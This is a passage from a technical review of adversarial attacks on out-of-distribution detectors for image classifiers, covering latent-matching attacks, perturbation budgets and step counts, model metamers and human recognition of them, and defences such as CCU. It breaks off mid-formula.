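Liang and colleagues last revised their paper in January 2021, and the detectors they attacked date from 2017 to 2020. By the coverage rule, an exact latent match also defeats any newer detector that computes its score from z alone. Of the 21 detectors that Krumpl and colleagues compared in 2026, seven use the classifier's outputs, four use the latent vector, and seven combine the two. An exact latent match defeats all 18 of these except ODIN, which needs a separate match because it alters the image first.

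Another detector, GradNorm, uses the size of a gradient as its score. If the gradient is taken with respect to the last layer's weights, it is the product of z and a vector computed from the probabilities, so a latent match also reproduces its score. The remaining two detectors, Gram and ATS, use features from several layers. Liang and colleagues defeated Gram by matching its score, but ATS would need its own attack.

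A latent match should therefore defeat 17 or 18 of the 21 detectors. This assumes an exact match, and Krumpl and colleagues did not test any attacks. Experiments on newer detectors have mostly used other objectives, such as maximising the score.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models*, Inkawhich, McDonald and Luley (2023) ran the test whose starting point is closest to the original's. They attacked CLIP, a model that places images and captions in a shared vector space. A user can turn CLIP into a classifier by writing a caption for each class and picking the class whose caption is closest to the image. The detector, MCM, is a form of maximum softmax probability computed from the similarities between the image and the captions.

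The attack started from uniform random noise and moved the image's vector towards that of a caption naming a chosen class. It also pushed the vector away from that of the original noise, which helped the images fool other models. The attacker needed the name of one class but no real photograph. Across 1,000 images, the AUROC was 0.002 when the classes were breeds of pets and 0 when they were 20 ImageNet classes. The detector accepted every image, and CLIP assigned each one to the intended class.

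These values are far below 0.5 because the attack aimed for the class caption rather than a typical photograph of the class, and the optimised noise matched the caption better than real photographs do. A two-sided detector could use this difference to flag the noise, but a paired match would remove the difference.

Inkawhich and colleagues also tested the images on a different CLIP model, which the attacker had not used. The detector accepted 69.4% of the images for the pets and 82.6% for the ImageNet classes. The AUROCs, 0.796 and 0.716, might suggest that it still worked fairly well, because AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no one would use. An evaluation of an attack should therefore also report FPR95.

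Stoica and colleagues tested newer scores by maximising them, starting from natural OOD images with CIFAR-10 as the ID data. Averaged over several OOD datasets, the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability was 0.578 at the smallest budget, 0.251 at the middle one and 0.038 at the largest. A paired match gives a stable AUROC of 0.5, whereas this attack gave a value near 0.5 only at the smallest budget and pushed it lower as the budget grew. FPR95 was already 92.6% at the smallest budget.

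At the largest budget, the AUROC was 0.032 for the energy score and 0.035 for GEN, a newer score based on the entropy of the probabilities. The most resistant of the basic scores was fDBD, which estimates how far the latent vector is from the boundaries between classes. Its AUROC fell to 0.179, and it accepted 99.6% of the attacked images.

Feature-based detectors are also vulnerable to such attacks. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (Fort, 2022) used small perturbations to move images across the in-distribution boundary in both directions. The perturbations worked against the maximum softmax probability, the Mahalanobis distance and the newer relative Mahalanobis distance, although the last of these and combinations of detectors lost less performance. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022) searched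 for the worst cases among several families of altered images. All ten of the strong detectors it tested did notably worse on more than one family. Three of them had been specially trained to resist small pixel changes but were vulnerable to geometric changes.

An attack on the classifier alone can give opposite results for different detectors. Lorenz and colleagues used PGD to alter ImageNet photographs so that a ResNet-50 misclassified them. On these images, the energy score had an AUROC of 0.001 and the Mahalanobis detector 0.9995. The attack made the classifier very confident but left a clear trace in its features. With DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the class, the same Mahalanobis detector's AUROC fell to 0.49. A detector's high AUROC against one attack is weak evidence that it will detect another, especially one that copies the features themselves.

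The attacks in later studies that come closest to copying features are the distribution-matching attack that raised ReAct's FPR95 to 95% and Borji's attack on the Mahalanobis detector. Borji's loss multiplies the Mahalanobis distance by a weight λ, and λ = 0.001 was enough to evade the detector completely. At least 99% of the images also kept their class with λ up to 0.02, but only 77% did at 0.05, because the attack put too much emphasis on the distance.

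In Borji's other tests, the results depended heavily on the detector and the network. A nearest-neighbour detector that compares only the directions of latent vectors never flagged his images, even before he added the distance to the loss. On a small vision transformer, the Mahalanobis detector flagged only 43% to 50% of the basic attack images, compared with 100% on the ResNet-18.

One version of the Mahalanobis detector, with a separate covariance matrix for each class, at first seemed to resist the stronger attack. But Borji had set its threshold on the same images he used to fit the detector, and it wrongly flagged 77% of new real images. Once he set the threshold on separate data, the attack evaded this detector too.

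## Perturbation budget, step count and success

The AUROC values near 0.5 come from attacks with particular budgets and step counts, and attacks with a smaller budget or fewer steps might have failed. A matching attack that starts from noise has no picture to preserve, so the budget ε only has to keep the result from turning into a real image.

In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) attacked classifiers and detectors, starting from noise and from unrelated photographs. They give two reasons for limiting how much the starting image changes. If it is a photograph, the limit preserves content that the attacker wants to keep. For example, a harmless picture meant to trigger a content filter should stay harmless. For any starting image, the limit also measures how close successful attacks are to that image. They also note that an attacker who starts from noise could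 relax the limit and succeed more often. In a matching attack, the limit can be relaxed only as long as the result still shows nothing real.

Mixing noise with a photograph shows roughly what a budget allows. If the noise is uniform and the photograph's values differ from mid-grey by a root mean square of 0.25, the L2 distance between them is about 148 at 224 by 224 pixels, but only about 21 at the 32 by 32 pixels of CIFAR-10. A budget of 20 would let an attacker move the large noise image 14% of the way to the photograph, while a budget of 10 would move the small one 47% of the way. A photograph is easy to recognise in a half-and-half mixture with noise, so at CIFAR-10 size a budget of 10 does not rule out an attack that adds a recognisable photograph, although a matching attack has no particular reason to move straight towards one.

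### How much change a match needs

The budget must also be large enough for a match to exist. We can estimate the minimum with a linear approximation. Let Δz be the target's latent vector minus the starting image's, and let A be the Jacobian ∂f/∂x at the starting image. A small change δ moves the latent vector by about Aδ, so the estimate is the length of the shortest δ for which Aδ = Δz.

Any part of δ in the null space of A adds length without moving the latent vector. The shortest solution has no such part, which means that it has the form δ = Aᵀλ for some vector λ. Substituting this gives AAᵀλ = Δz. If the rows of A are linearly independent, AAᵀ has an inverse, and

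δ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹Δz = A⁺Δz

where A⁺ is the pseudoinverse of A. The length of this change depends on the singular values σ_i of A, which measure how strongly the latent vector responds in different directions:

‖δ‖² = Σ_i g_i² / σ_i²

Here g_i is the component of Δz in the i-th of these directions. The necessary change is therefore at least ‖Δz‖ divided by the largest singular value and at most ‖Δz‖ divided by the smallest, which is the limit given earlier. In the four-pixel example both singular values are √2, so the two limits are equal.

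In a real network, the singular values may be far apart. Suppose two latent directions have singular values of 2 and 0.2, with a gap of 1 to close in each. Closing the first gap takes an input change of 0.5 and closing the second takes a change of 5, so nearly the whole budget goes to the direction in which the network responds weakly.

This also explains why increasing the budget brings diminishing returns. With no budget, the latent error in this example is 1.41. The best change of length 0.5 reduces it to 0.96, mostly by closing the first gap. Raising the budget to 1 reduces the error only to 0.83, and it reaches zero at a budget of about 5.02. An attack with too small a budget therefore tends to match the features that respond strongly to the pixels and miss the others.

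The estimate has three main weaknesses:

- **Curvature.** The Jacobian changes as the image moves. In a smooth network the neglected error grows roughly with the square of the change, so doubling the change quadruples it. In a ReLU network the estimate is exact until the image leaves its polytope, after which the true distance may be longer or shorter.
- **Missing rank.** If all the units behind a latent entry are off, no small change can move that entry, although a larger one might switch a unit on.
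- **Clipping.** A black pixel cannot become darker. If half the pixel values could not move in the direction required, and the other half were equally sensitive on average, the necessary change would be about √2 times as long.

Clipping probably matters more for a medical scan with a black background than for uniform noise, where only about 5% of values lie within 0.05 of a given end of the range.

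Liang and colleagues report neither the latent gaps nor the singular values for their classifiers, so nobody can compare this estimate with their budgets.

### The settings in the original experiments

Liang and colleagues' L2 budgets are easier to compare across image sizes when expressed as changes per pixel value. Dividing ε by the square root of the number of pixel values gives the root-mean-square change per value when the attack uses its whole budget. The table assumes three colour values per pixel, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column converts the change to the 0 to 255 scale of an 8-bit image.

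| Experiment | Starting image | ε | N | Change per value | In steps of 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 | X-ray, CT scan | 5 | 10,000 | 0.013 | 3.3 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | Noise | 20 | 10,000 | 0.052 | 13 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-121 | Noise | 30 | 10,000 | 0.077 | 20 |
| Retinal scans | Photograph of the back of the eye | 10 | 10,000 | 0.026 | 6.6 |
| Retinal scans | Noise | 20 | 10,000 | 0.052 | 13 |
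| COVID-19 lung scans | X-ray, noise | 20 | 10,000 | 0.052 | 13 |
| Traffic signs | Noise | 10 | 10,000 | 0.18 | 46 |
| Glow, faces | Colour spiral | 10 | 10,000 | 0.090 | 23 |
| ODIN, Gram matrices | Noise | 10 | 100 | 0.18 | 46 |
| Mahalanobis | Noise | 10 | 1,000 | 0.18 | 46 |
| JEM | Colour spiral | 10 | 1,000 | 0.18 | 46 |
| Outlier Exposure, Deep Ensemble, confidence-calibrated classifier | Noise | 10 | 10,000 | 0.18 | 46 |

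The retinal and lung scans are greyscale. If the attack treated them as having one value per pixel instead of three, the changes in those rows would be √3 times as large.

The X-ray and CT runs on ImageNet had a budget of 3.3 steps per value, less than half of the 8 that researchers commonly allow for a barely visible change to a photograph. The budget on CIFAR-10 was almost six times that common limit. It allowed 3.5 times as much change per value as the budget for noise on ImageNet, even though its ε was 10 rather than 20.

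These figures are upper limits, and the attack may not have needed all of the change they allow. Sehwag and colleagues report the average change their attack made in one test, where it had to reach a chosen class on a CIFAR-10 classifier and evade a detector of adversarial examples. The L2 change averaged 1.24 when the attack started from CIFAR-10 images and 1.00 when it started from ImageNet images, about a tenth of the budget that Liang and colleagues allowed on images of this size. Reaching a class is easier than matching a latent vector, so the comparison suggests only that some of the CIFAR-10 budgets were larger than necessary.

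Liang and colleagues ran each experiment at one setting and did not vary the budget alone. On ImageNet the budget and the starting image changed together, so the higher AUROC of the X-ray and CT runs has two possible explanations. Noise may be an easier starting image than an X-ray, or the X-ray runs may have had too small a budget. Running the X-ray with a budget of 20 and the noise with a budget of 5 would have distinguished between them.

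The lung-scan experiment comes closest to such a test, because the X-ray and the noise both had a budget of 20. The attack matched most targets closely from either start, so an X-ray can work well as a starting image with a larger budget, at least on that classifier. Because both starts succeeded, the experiment does not show which is better.

### Step size, restarts and cost

With Liang and colleagues' step size, α = ε/100, 100 plain normalised steps, as many as the ODIN and Gram attacks take, could only just reach the edge of the ball. That would have left no steps for following a curved path or making corrections near the match. With 10,000 steps, the path can be 100 times as long as the radius.

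The 100-step runs are less surprising given that their code uses the Adamax optimiser. On a CIFAR-10 image, its first step has an L2 length of about √3,072 × ε/100, or 0.55ε. Two such steps in the same direction would pass the edge of the ε-ball, so almost all of the 100 steps are left for refinement.

The number of values each attack had to match doesn't explain the differences in step count. The attack on ODIN matched ten logits in 100 steps, while the attack on Outlier Exposure used 10,000 steps to match the same number on CIFAR-10. The attack on Glow's likelihood also used 10,000 steps, though it matched only a single number. Liang and colleagues don't explain these choices.

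A poorly conditioned match needs many steps as well as a large budget. In the example with singular values of 2 and 0.2, suppose plain gradient descent, without normalisation, uses a step size that closes the first gap in one step. Each step then closes only 1% of what remains of the second gap, so reducing that gap to 1% of its original size takes about 460 steps. Long searches can therefore keep improving the match slowly after most of the drop in loss.

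Restarts help only with some kinds of failure. If 28% of runs failed because of unlucky initial noise, and repeated runs failed independently, three attempts per target would leave only about 2% of targets unmatched. But if the budget is too small for a target, every restart will fail. Repeating the X-ray and CT runs would therefore have helped identify why their AUROC was higher.

Running 10,000 steps on ResNet-18 for each pairing of three starting images with 1,000 targets takes 30 million forward and backward passes, about as many as training the network for 23 epochs on ImageNet's 1.28 million images. Every restart would add another 30 million. A researcher testing a detector on thousands of images has a good reason to use fewer steps, but an attacker who wants one image needs only 10,000 passes.

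The detector can add to the computing time. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, needed 2.75 hours on one graphics card to evaluate a detector under attack. They report that evaluation takes five times as long with scores based on distances between features.

### What happens when the budget grows

Other researchers have varied the budget, but they mostly started from natural images, raised a score or class probability instead of matching a target sample, and used the L∞ norm. On a CIFAR-10 image, even an L∞ budget of 16/255 allows an L2 change of at most 3.5, so all the budgets in these experiments are well below the original attack's L2 budget of 10. Lorenz and colleagues warn that the lack of uniform attack parameters makes it hard to judge detectors across studies.

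Sehwag and colleagues come closest to the missing comparison, because they tested noise and photographs with equal budgets. Their attack chose a class at random and used PGD to raise its probability. The table gives two of their tests on CIFAR-10 classifiers, with ε in steps of 1/255. The ODIN columns show FPR95 on an ordinary DenseNet classifier. The other columns show how often the attack reached the chosen class on a different network, trained on adversarial examples with ε up to 8. VOC12 is a set of photographs of everyday objects.

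| Starting images | ODIN, ε = 8 | ODIN, ε = 16 | Class reached, ε = 1 | Class reached, ε = 8 | Class reached, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.8% | 97.4% | 3.2% | 44.9% | 83.8% |
| VOC12 | 74.4% | 97.4% | 3.5% | 54.9% | 91.0% |
| Internet photographs | 81.6% | 98.7% | 3.6% | 46.3% | 83.9% |
| Handwritten digits | 72.6% | 99.8% | 1.0% | 5.1% | 11.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 0% | 4.2% | 11.0% | 88.6% | 100% |

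Noise was by far the worst starting point against ODIN and the best one against the hardened classifier. But when Sehwag and colleagues replaced the DenseNet with a wide residual network, ODIN accepted nearly all of the optimised noise. Whether noise is an easier starting point than a natural image therefore depends on the detector and network under attack, even at equal budgets.

Testing at a single budget can also badly understate what an attack can do. Sehwag and colleagues repeated the attack on the hardened classifier, this time targeting the class that the network considered least likely for each image. Starting from noise, the attack succeeded 0% of the time at ε = 1, 6.1% at ε = 8 and 100% at ε = 16.

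A larger budget made almost no difference against another detector, the confidence-calibrated classifier. With ImageNet pictures as the starting images, its FPR95 rose only from 46.4% at ε = 8 to 47.5% at ε = 16, and it did not approach 100% even without any limit on the perturbation. Sehwag and colleagues suspect that the network's gradients gave the search too little information.

The matching attack seems to have done better against this kind of classifier. Liang and colleagues matched latent vectors on the same network design, also trained on CIFAR-10, and got an AUROC of 0.576. If only 47.5% of their images had matched and the rest had failed completely, the AUROC would have been about 0.76. Their larger budget probably doesn't explain the better result, since removing the limit didn't help the other attack. Using 10,000 steps instead of 100 could have helped, and so could matching a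 target sample, which gives the search an error to reduce in every latent entry instead of a single class probability to raise.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues measured the AUROC at two budgets, again with CIFAR-10 as the ID data, and averaged the results over eight OOD datasets. The classifier in the table is a vision transformer without special protection. The relative Mahalanobis score subtracts the distance to the training data as a whole, and OpenMax recalibrates the logits to allow for unknown classes.

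| Score | No attack | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.975 | 0.280 | 0.172 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.995 | 0.571 | 0.495 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.951 | 0.493 | 0.446 |
| OpenMax | 0.984 | 0.355 | 0.291 |

Most of the drop in AUROC comes from the first half of the budget. The first 4/255 lowers the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability by 0.695, and the second 4/255 lowers it by another 0.108. The other three scores follow the same pattern. Some of this flattening is unavoidable because AUROC cannot fall below zero, but the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score levels off far above that limit. These attacks ran for only ten steps, so a longer search might have lowered AUROC further.

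This attack did not copy any target samples, even though its Mahalanobis value of 0.495 is close to the 0.5 expected from a perfect match. An average near 0.5 can combine very different results. For the relative Mahalanobis score at 8/255, the AUROC was 0.235 on pictures of birds and 0.621 on COIL-100, a set of photographs of objects. Before the attack, the birds were the hardest OOD images for this score, with an AUROC of 0.760.

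OOD images that resemble the training data might need a smaller change, because their scores start closer to the threshold. Fort tested such near-OOD images at several perturbation strengths, with CIFAR-100 as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. The attack worked on this pair and also on images of house numbers, which are much less similar to the ID data. A detector based on CLIP was vulnerable too.

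At a budget of 8/255, the advantage of starting close to the training data seems to disappear for unprotected detectors. In *HALO*, Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025) attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with Outlier Exposure. Its AUROC fell from 0.906 to 0.002 on CIFAR-100 pictures and from 0.997 to 0.000 on house numbers. Both attacks succeeded almost completely, so only smaller budgets could reveal a difference between them.

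### What happens when the search runs longer

Step counts matter less than budgets in most of these experiments. Sehwag and colleagues' attacks usually converged within 100 steps. Azizmalayeri and colleagues tried between 1 and 100 steps on three detectors designed to resist attacks, and found that 10 were enough for two of them and 50 for the third. They also tried AutoAttack, which runs four attacks and keeps the most damaging result, on the third detector. It lowered the AUROC only from 0.862 to 0.861.

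Lyons Keenan and colleagues give the most detailed figures. They attacked OOD images with a budget of 8/255 and averaged the AUROC of their own hardened detector over six datasets.

| Steps | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8015 |
| 10 | 0.7978 |
| 20 | 0.7965 |
| 40 | 0.7959 |
| 80 | 0.7957 |
| 120 | 0.7956 |

Using 24 times as many steps lowered the AUROC by less than 0.006. These attacks used a step size of 2.5ε/N for N steps, so the total path length was always 2.5ε, slightly more than the diameter of the ball. The experiment therefore tests whether finer steps help. Under the rule α = ε/100, more steps would also have allowed a longer path.

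More steps can still make a large difference when the gradients are poor. Sehwag and colleagues describe adversarial logit pairing, a defence that seemed to make ImageNet classifiers more robust. Other researchers then increased the number of PGD steps, and the added robustness almost vanished.

The early plateaus may also not apply to latent matching. An attack that raises a score can stop once the image is past the detector's threshold, and overshooting does no harm. A latent match has to bring hundreds of entries to particular values, including those that respond weakly to the pixels, and overshooting counts as error. The recipe for model metamers uses 24,000 steps with a shrinking step size for this kind of task. Liang and colleagues show how the loss changes over 1,000 steps in one example, from the attack on JEM, which had to match only ten logits. Measuring how quickly the error falls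 for a full latent vector, and how small it can become within a given budget, would require varying both the budget and the step count on the same images.

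## Whether the matched input is still out of distribution

If a matching attack turns noise into a recognisable cat, a detector that accepts the image has not failed. The cat may be grainy or oddly coloured, but that is only a covariate shift, which a classifier trained on cats should handle. The attack succeeds only if the optimised image matches its target's representation in the network and still shows none of the classes. The matching error and the AUROC don't measure whether the image shows one of the classes, because both are calculated only from values the network computes.

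The matched inputs in the ImageNet runs that began with a medical scan were still out of distribution, because the budget was far too small to turn an X-ray into anything else. The larger CIFAR-10 budget could have allowed a visible picture, so someone had to look at the results. Liang and colleagues inspected the images themselves and report that the noise images for ImageNet were unrecognisable and that those for CIFAR-10 looked like random noise, with one exception. They did not show the images to people who knew nothing about the experiment. Their judgement is probably reliable for plain static, but less so for images with hints of an object.

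### What people recognise

The best controlled evidence comes from Feather and colleagues, who tested whether people could recognise model metamers. They used 400 ImageNet photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories such as bear, bicycle and clock. Participants saw an image for 0.3 seconds, followed by a noise pattern, and then chose one of the 16 categories, so guessing would be correct 6.25% of the time. No participant saw two versions of the same photograph, so they couldn't identify a metamer by remembering the original. In a laboratory pilot of the same task, people classified 88.8% of natural images correctly, and the online participants did at least as well.

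The first two experiments tested ten vision networks. People recognised fewer of the metamers matched at later layers and were near chance at the latest ones, although the networks still put the metamers in the right category. Further experiments used networks trained in different ways. Self-supervised networks learn without labels, for example by giving similar features to different crops of the same image. Networks trained on stylised images, which have altered textures, rely more on shape. Adversarially trained networks learn from adversarial examples with their correct labels.

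| Networks | Participants | Human recognition of late-layer metamers |
|---|---|---|
| Five trained on ImageNet | 22 | Near chance |
| Five pretrained on larger datasets | 21 | Near chance |
| Three self-supervised ResNet-50s | 21 | Close to chance |
| One self-supervised AlexNet | 23 | Close to chance |
| ResNet-50 and AlexNet, stylised images | 21 | No better than with ordinary training |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50s | 20 | Clearly better, but incomplete |
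| Adversarially trained AlexNets | 20 | Clearly better, but incomplete |

If people recognise a share r of the images and guess on the rest, their accuracy is r + (1 − r)/16. An accuracy of 10% would mean they recognised only 4% of the images.

A metamer could also look like a class other than its target. If a bear's metamer looked like a dog, the test would count "dog" as an error, but a detector would be right to accept the image. Participants should then tend to give the same wrong answers, but Feather and colleagues found no reliable pattern in the errors on late-layer metamers. Differences in how closely the activations matched also did not predict which metamers people recognised, so poor matching was not the cause of the low recognition.

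These results support Liang and colleagues' visual judgement, because the metamer search could change the noise by any amount, yet with ordinary networks it rarely produced a picture. A tight limit on the change therefore does not explain why the images stay meaningless.

One weakness of the test for judging an attack is that participants could not answer "none of these". Accuracy near chance shows that people cannot identify the category, but they can score above chance without accepting the image as a real example of it. Feather and colleagues note that people can score above chance in a 16-way choice even on severely distorted images. A better test of an attack would ask whether the image shows any of the classes.

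Testing whether two images look the same would be too strict, because a distorted but recognisable cat would fail just as static would. People could easily tell either from the original photograph. *MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2026) used such a test to study human vision directly. Participants saw two images and then decided which of them a third one matched.

### Networks that turn noise into pictures

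The exception was JEM, the combined classifier and density model. Liang and colleagues replaced the noise with a coloured spiral for this model because many of the resulting images looked like CIFAR-10 pictures, though they do not say how many. If they had kept the noise runs, an AUROC near 0.5 would have meant little, because accepting the images would often have been correct.

An attacker may try several starting images and keep whichever works, so switching starting images is legitimate. But the spiral results are harder to judge than static. Liang and colleagues compare them to Frankenstein's monsters, made from twisted parts of objects with paint poured over them, and say they belong to none of the ten classes. Other people might see a badly drawn aeroplane in some of them. A test with independent viewers would be most useful for these images.

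Liang and colleagues suggest that JEM's training explains the exception. The training makes real training images more probable under the model and its own generated images less probable. JEM generates these images by repeatedly following its own gradients, often starting from noise. A matching attack that starts from noise also follows the network's gradients, so it may end up at the kind of image that JEM learned to generate. Liang and colleagues compare this process to adversarial training.

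Adversarially trained classifiers behave in a similar way. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) optimised images to match a target image's latent vector in two ResNet-50s, one trained normally and one trained adversarially. They started from Gaussian noise or unrelated photographs and took 10,000 steps. The nominal limit of 1,000 on the size of the perturbation was too large to have any effect. With the adversarially trained network, the results resembled the target from either kind of start. With the normally trained network, noise produced nothing meaningful, and photographs mostly kept their original appearance.

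The adversarially trained network's latent vector even held enough information to recover pictures of objects outside the training classes, so it records visual content in general and not only what distinguishes those classes. If an attack's target were an OOD image that the detector wrongly accepts, a successful match would therefore probably look like that image.

Engstrom and colleagues also repeated the search with an L2 limit around the starting image, which makes it almost the same as Algorithm 1. For the ordinary network, they consistently found close matches near the starting image. For the adversarially trained one, they found no close match until the limit was much larger than the changes of length 3 used in its training. Even under a small limit, when the match was still poor, some features of the target appeared in the image. An attacker would therefore have to choose between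 an image that does not match and one that looks increasingly like the target.

Engstrom and colleagues judged resemblance by eye, as Liang and colleagues did. Feather and colleagues confirmed the improvement in experiments with human participants, who nevertheless failed to recognise some of the late-layer metamers of every adversarially trained network. Training with random changes of the same size did not help. Across 25 adversarially trained networks, the rank correlation between resistance to adversarial examples and how recognisable the metamers were was 0.31, which was not statistically significant.

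### Whether a second network would notice

A defender could run a second classifier and flag any input on which the two disagree, which should work if matched images fool only the network that the attacker used. Feather and colleagues tested 28 other networks on the metamers of an ordinary ResNet-50, and these networks generally misclassified the metamers matched at late layers. They conclude that each network is insensitive to some differences that other networks detect. Across 219 network layers, the metamers that other networks classified correctly were largely the ones that people recognised, so other networks can provide a quick first check on whether an image is meaningless.

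Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, repeated the test with 120 photographs. Twelve other networks, six ordinary and six adversarially trained, assigned each metamer to one of 12 categories, so random guessing would be right 8.3% of the time.

| ResNet-50 that the metamers match | Layer matched | Ordinary observers | Adversarially trained observers |
|---|---|---|---|
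| Ordinary | Input pixels | 99.9% | 98.9% |
| Ordinary | Middle | 93.9% | 88.3% |
| Ordinary | Late | 31.0% | 12.1% |
| Adversarially trained | Late | 99.4% | 99.0% |

Metamers that match the input pixels are almost copies of the photographs, so the first row shows roughly how often an observer disagrees about a real image. An adversarially trained second network would disagree on about 1% of real images and 88% of late-layer metamers. That would make a good detector, but the test uses only 12 broad categories. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes, two networks often disagree about ordinary photographs too, such as on the breed of a dog. The late layer in this experiment also has 25,088 values, compared with 2,048 in ResNet-50's latent vector, so a latent match could transfer differently.

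The last row also suggests that networks can recognise metamers more readily than people do. The observer networks correctly classified nearly all the late-layer metamers of the adversarially trained ResNet-50, whereas Feather and colleagues' human participants did not fully recognise the metamers of such networks. However, the two studies used different layers and categories, so their figures are not directly comparable.

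How recognisable a match is also depends on the search. The target photograph is itself a perfect match for any network, so a search may return a recognisable image even if meaningless matches also exist. Tausani and colleagues tested this with a method that keeps the output for one class close to its value for a reference image, while pushing the features at an earlier layer as far from the reference's as possible. It searches with an evolutionary algorithm and an image generator instead of changing pixels by gradient descent.

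When the method pushed the late-layer features of the adversarially trained ResNet-50 away, ordinary observers classified 72.1% of the resulting images correctly, compared with 99.4% of the metamers. Searching for difference therefore produced less recognisable images than matching alone. But the search held only one output fixed, and an attacker who has to match the whole latent vector has less freedom to vary the image.

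The ordinary ResNet-50 gave the opposite result, with 77.9% correct against 31.0% for metamers. The generator learned from natural images, which may have kept the search close to real pictures. An ordinary network therefore accepts both recognisable and meaningless images, and unrestricted gradient descent from noise tends to find the meaningless ones.

### Matching several networks at once

An attacker who knows about the second network can match both. Lukas and colleagues predicted that matching several networks would make metamers more recognisable, because the networks share the features their task requires but not their individual quirks. If so, an attack on enough networks would fail because the matched input would look like a real picture. But when Liang and colleagues attacked their ensemble of six adversarially trained networks, the images still looked like random noise.

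Lukas and colleagues matched sets of three or four ImageNet networks at 20%, 50% and 80% of their depth. At 80%, four ordinary convolutional networks gave recognisable images, as did three adversarially trained ones. Four ordinary vision transformers gave images that were neither natural-looking nor recognisable. Adversarially trained transformers gave natural-looking images that other networks often assigned to different classes, so an image can look natural without showing the right object, or any object.

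The measured improvement was substantial but incomplete. On average, other networks assigned the original class to 41.9% of the late-layer metamers, with wide variation, compared with less than 20% in most earlier experiments. In a separate test of 100 randomly chosen sets of 2 to 10 networks, matched at the middle layer, the average was 75.1%. Lukas and colleagues evaluated the metamers using other networks and image-quality measures, but did not test them with people.

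The table compares the conflicting results. All the searches in it started from noise.

| Study | Networks matched | Quantity matched | Budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Six adversarially trained, CIFAR-10 | 60 logits | L2 norm of 10 | Noise |
| Liang and colleagues | JEM, CIFAR-10 | 10 logits | L2 norm of 10 | Often like CIFAR-10 pictures |
| Engstrom and colleagues | One adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Latent vector | No effective limit | Resembles the target |
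| Lukas and colleagues | Four ordinary convolutional networks | Features at 80% depth | No effective limit | Recognisable |
| Lukas and colleagues | Four ordinary transformers | Features at 80% depth | No effective limit | Unrecognisable |

The small number of logits and the budget cannot fully explain why the matched images in Liang and colleagues' result stayed meaningless. Their 60 logits rule out far fewer images than a feature map at 80% depth, which typically contains tens of thousands of values. But JEM has only ten logits, and matching them under the same budget often produced pictures. The training must therefore matter as well. JEM learned from images generated from noise. Adversarial training usually covers only small changes to real photographs, so it may do less to shape the gradients that an attack follows from noise.

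The difference from Engstrom and colleagues, whose adversarially trained network did produce pictures from noise, is still unexplained. It could be because they matched a whole latent vector or because they set no effective limit on the change. Lukas and colleagues limited the change with their convolutional set, and an L∞ budget of 8/255 severely reduced how often networks assigned the images to the right class. This limit is tighter than the one Liang and colleagues set for noise on ImageNet. But the result doesn't separate images that matched and remained meaningless from images that never matched, and only the former would fool a detector.

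To settle the conflict, researchers would have to optimise noise to match the logits, latent vectors and feature maps of real data in the same set of networks, with and without a limit on how much the noise can change. They would then discard the failed matches and ask people whether each remaining image shows any of the classes.

### Sounds and graphs

Feather and colleagues found the same effect in audio, using metamers for two networks that recognise spoken words. Twenty participants listened to two-second clips and chose the word in the middle of each clip from 793 options. Their accuracy fell sharply for late-layer metamers, which sound like noise.

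In *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) applied the method to graphs, which are nodes joined by edges. In a citation network, for example, each node is a paper, its features record the words it contains, and the edges are citations. A graph neural network combines a node's features with those of its neighbours to predict a label such as the paper's topic.

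Xu and colleagues kept the graph's edges fixed, replaced the node features with random ones of similar mean and spread, and optimised the random features to match the activations of the network's first layer. They tested six network designs on five datasets. On the citation network Cora, a standard graph convolutional network gave 96.4% of the nodes the same label as before, although the cosine similarity between the new and old features was only 0.114. Across all 30 combinations of design and dataset, the similarity ranged from 0.023 to 0.463, and between 81.7% and 99.9% of the labels stayed the same. Matching deeper layers left the features further from the originals.

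It is harder to say whether these inputs are OOD. People can't tell at a glance whether a list of words describes a real paper, so Xu and colleagues used low similarity to the original as a substitute for human judgement. But two real papers on the same topic may also share few words. The experiment shows that very different inputs share a representation, but it doesn't show that the new ones are unlike real data, because it gives no typical similarity between real nodes for comparison.

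Changing the edges instead of the features did not work. For two network designs, the generated graphs were almost identical in structure to the originals, yet only about 80% of the labels stayed the same. Xu and colleagues take this to suggest that such metamers do not exist for these networks. A failed search is weak evidence for that, especially since an edge is either present or absent, so the search had to use approximate gradients. But the same approximation worked for word features, which are also either present or absent in most of the datasets.

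Xu and colleagues tested transfer by retraining each network on the metamers of every other network and measuring its accuracy on the original data. The losses they report are modest, although they describe some of the failures as dramatic. On PubMed, another citation network, accuracy ranged from 75.8% to 78.4% after training on the original features and from 71.1% to 78.4% after training on metamers. The metamers therefore kept most of the information that other network designs need. This does not contradict the poor transfer of image metamers, because a retrained network can learn to use unfamiliar features, whereas the networks that Feather and colleagues tested had to classify the metamers without further training.

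## Detectors that resist, and how far

A matching attack defeats any detector whose score depends only on the matched quantity. A defender can score something the attacker has not copied, such as the pixels or the classifier's reaction to noise, or train the classifier so that no image near the starting image has a real photograph's latent vector. An attacker who knows about either defence can add the new quantity to the loss or choose another starting image, so a defence should also be tested against those changes.

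### Density on the pixels

Certified Certain Uncertainty (CCU) is the one method that Liang and colleagues tried and failed to break. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, designed it to give low confidence to any image far from the training data. CCU combines an ordinary classifier with two density models, one fitted to ID images and one to a large, varied collection of other images. For M classes, its probability for class y is

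p(y|x) = [p(y|x, in) · p(x|in) + (1/M) · p(x|out)] / [p(x|in) + p(x|out)]

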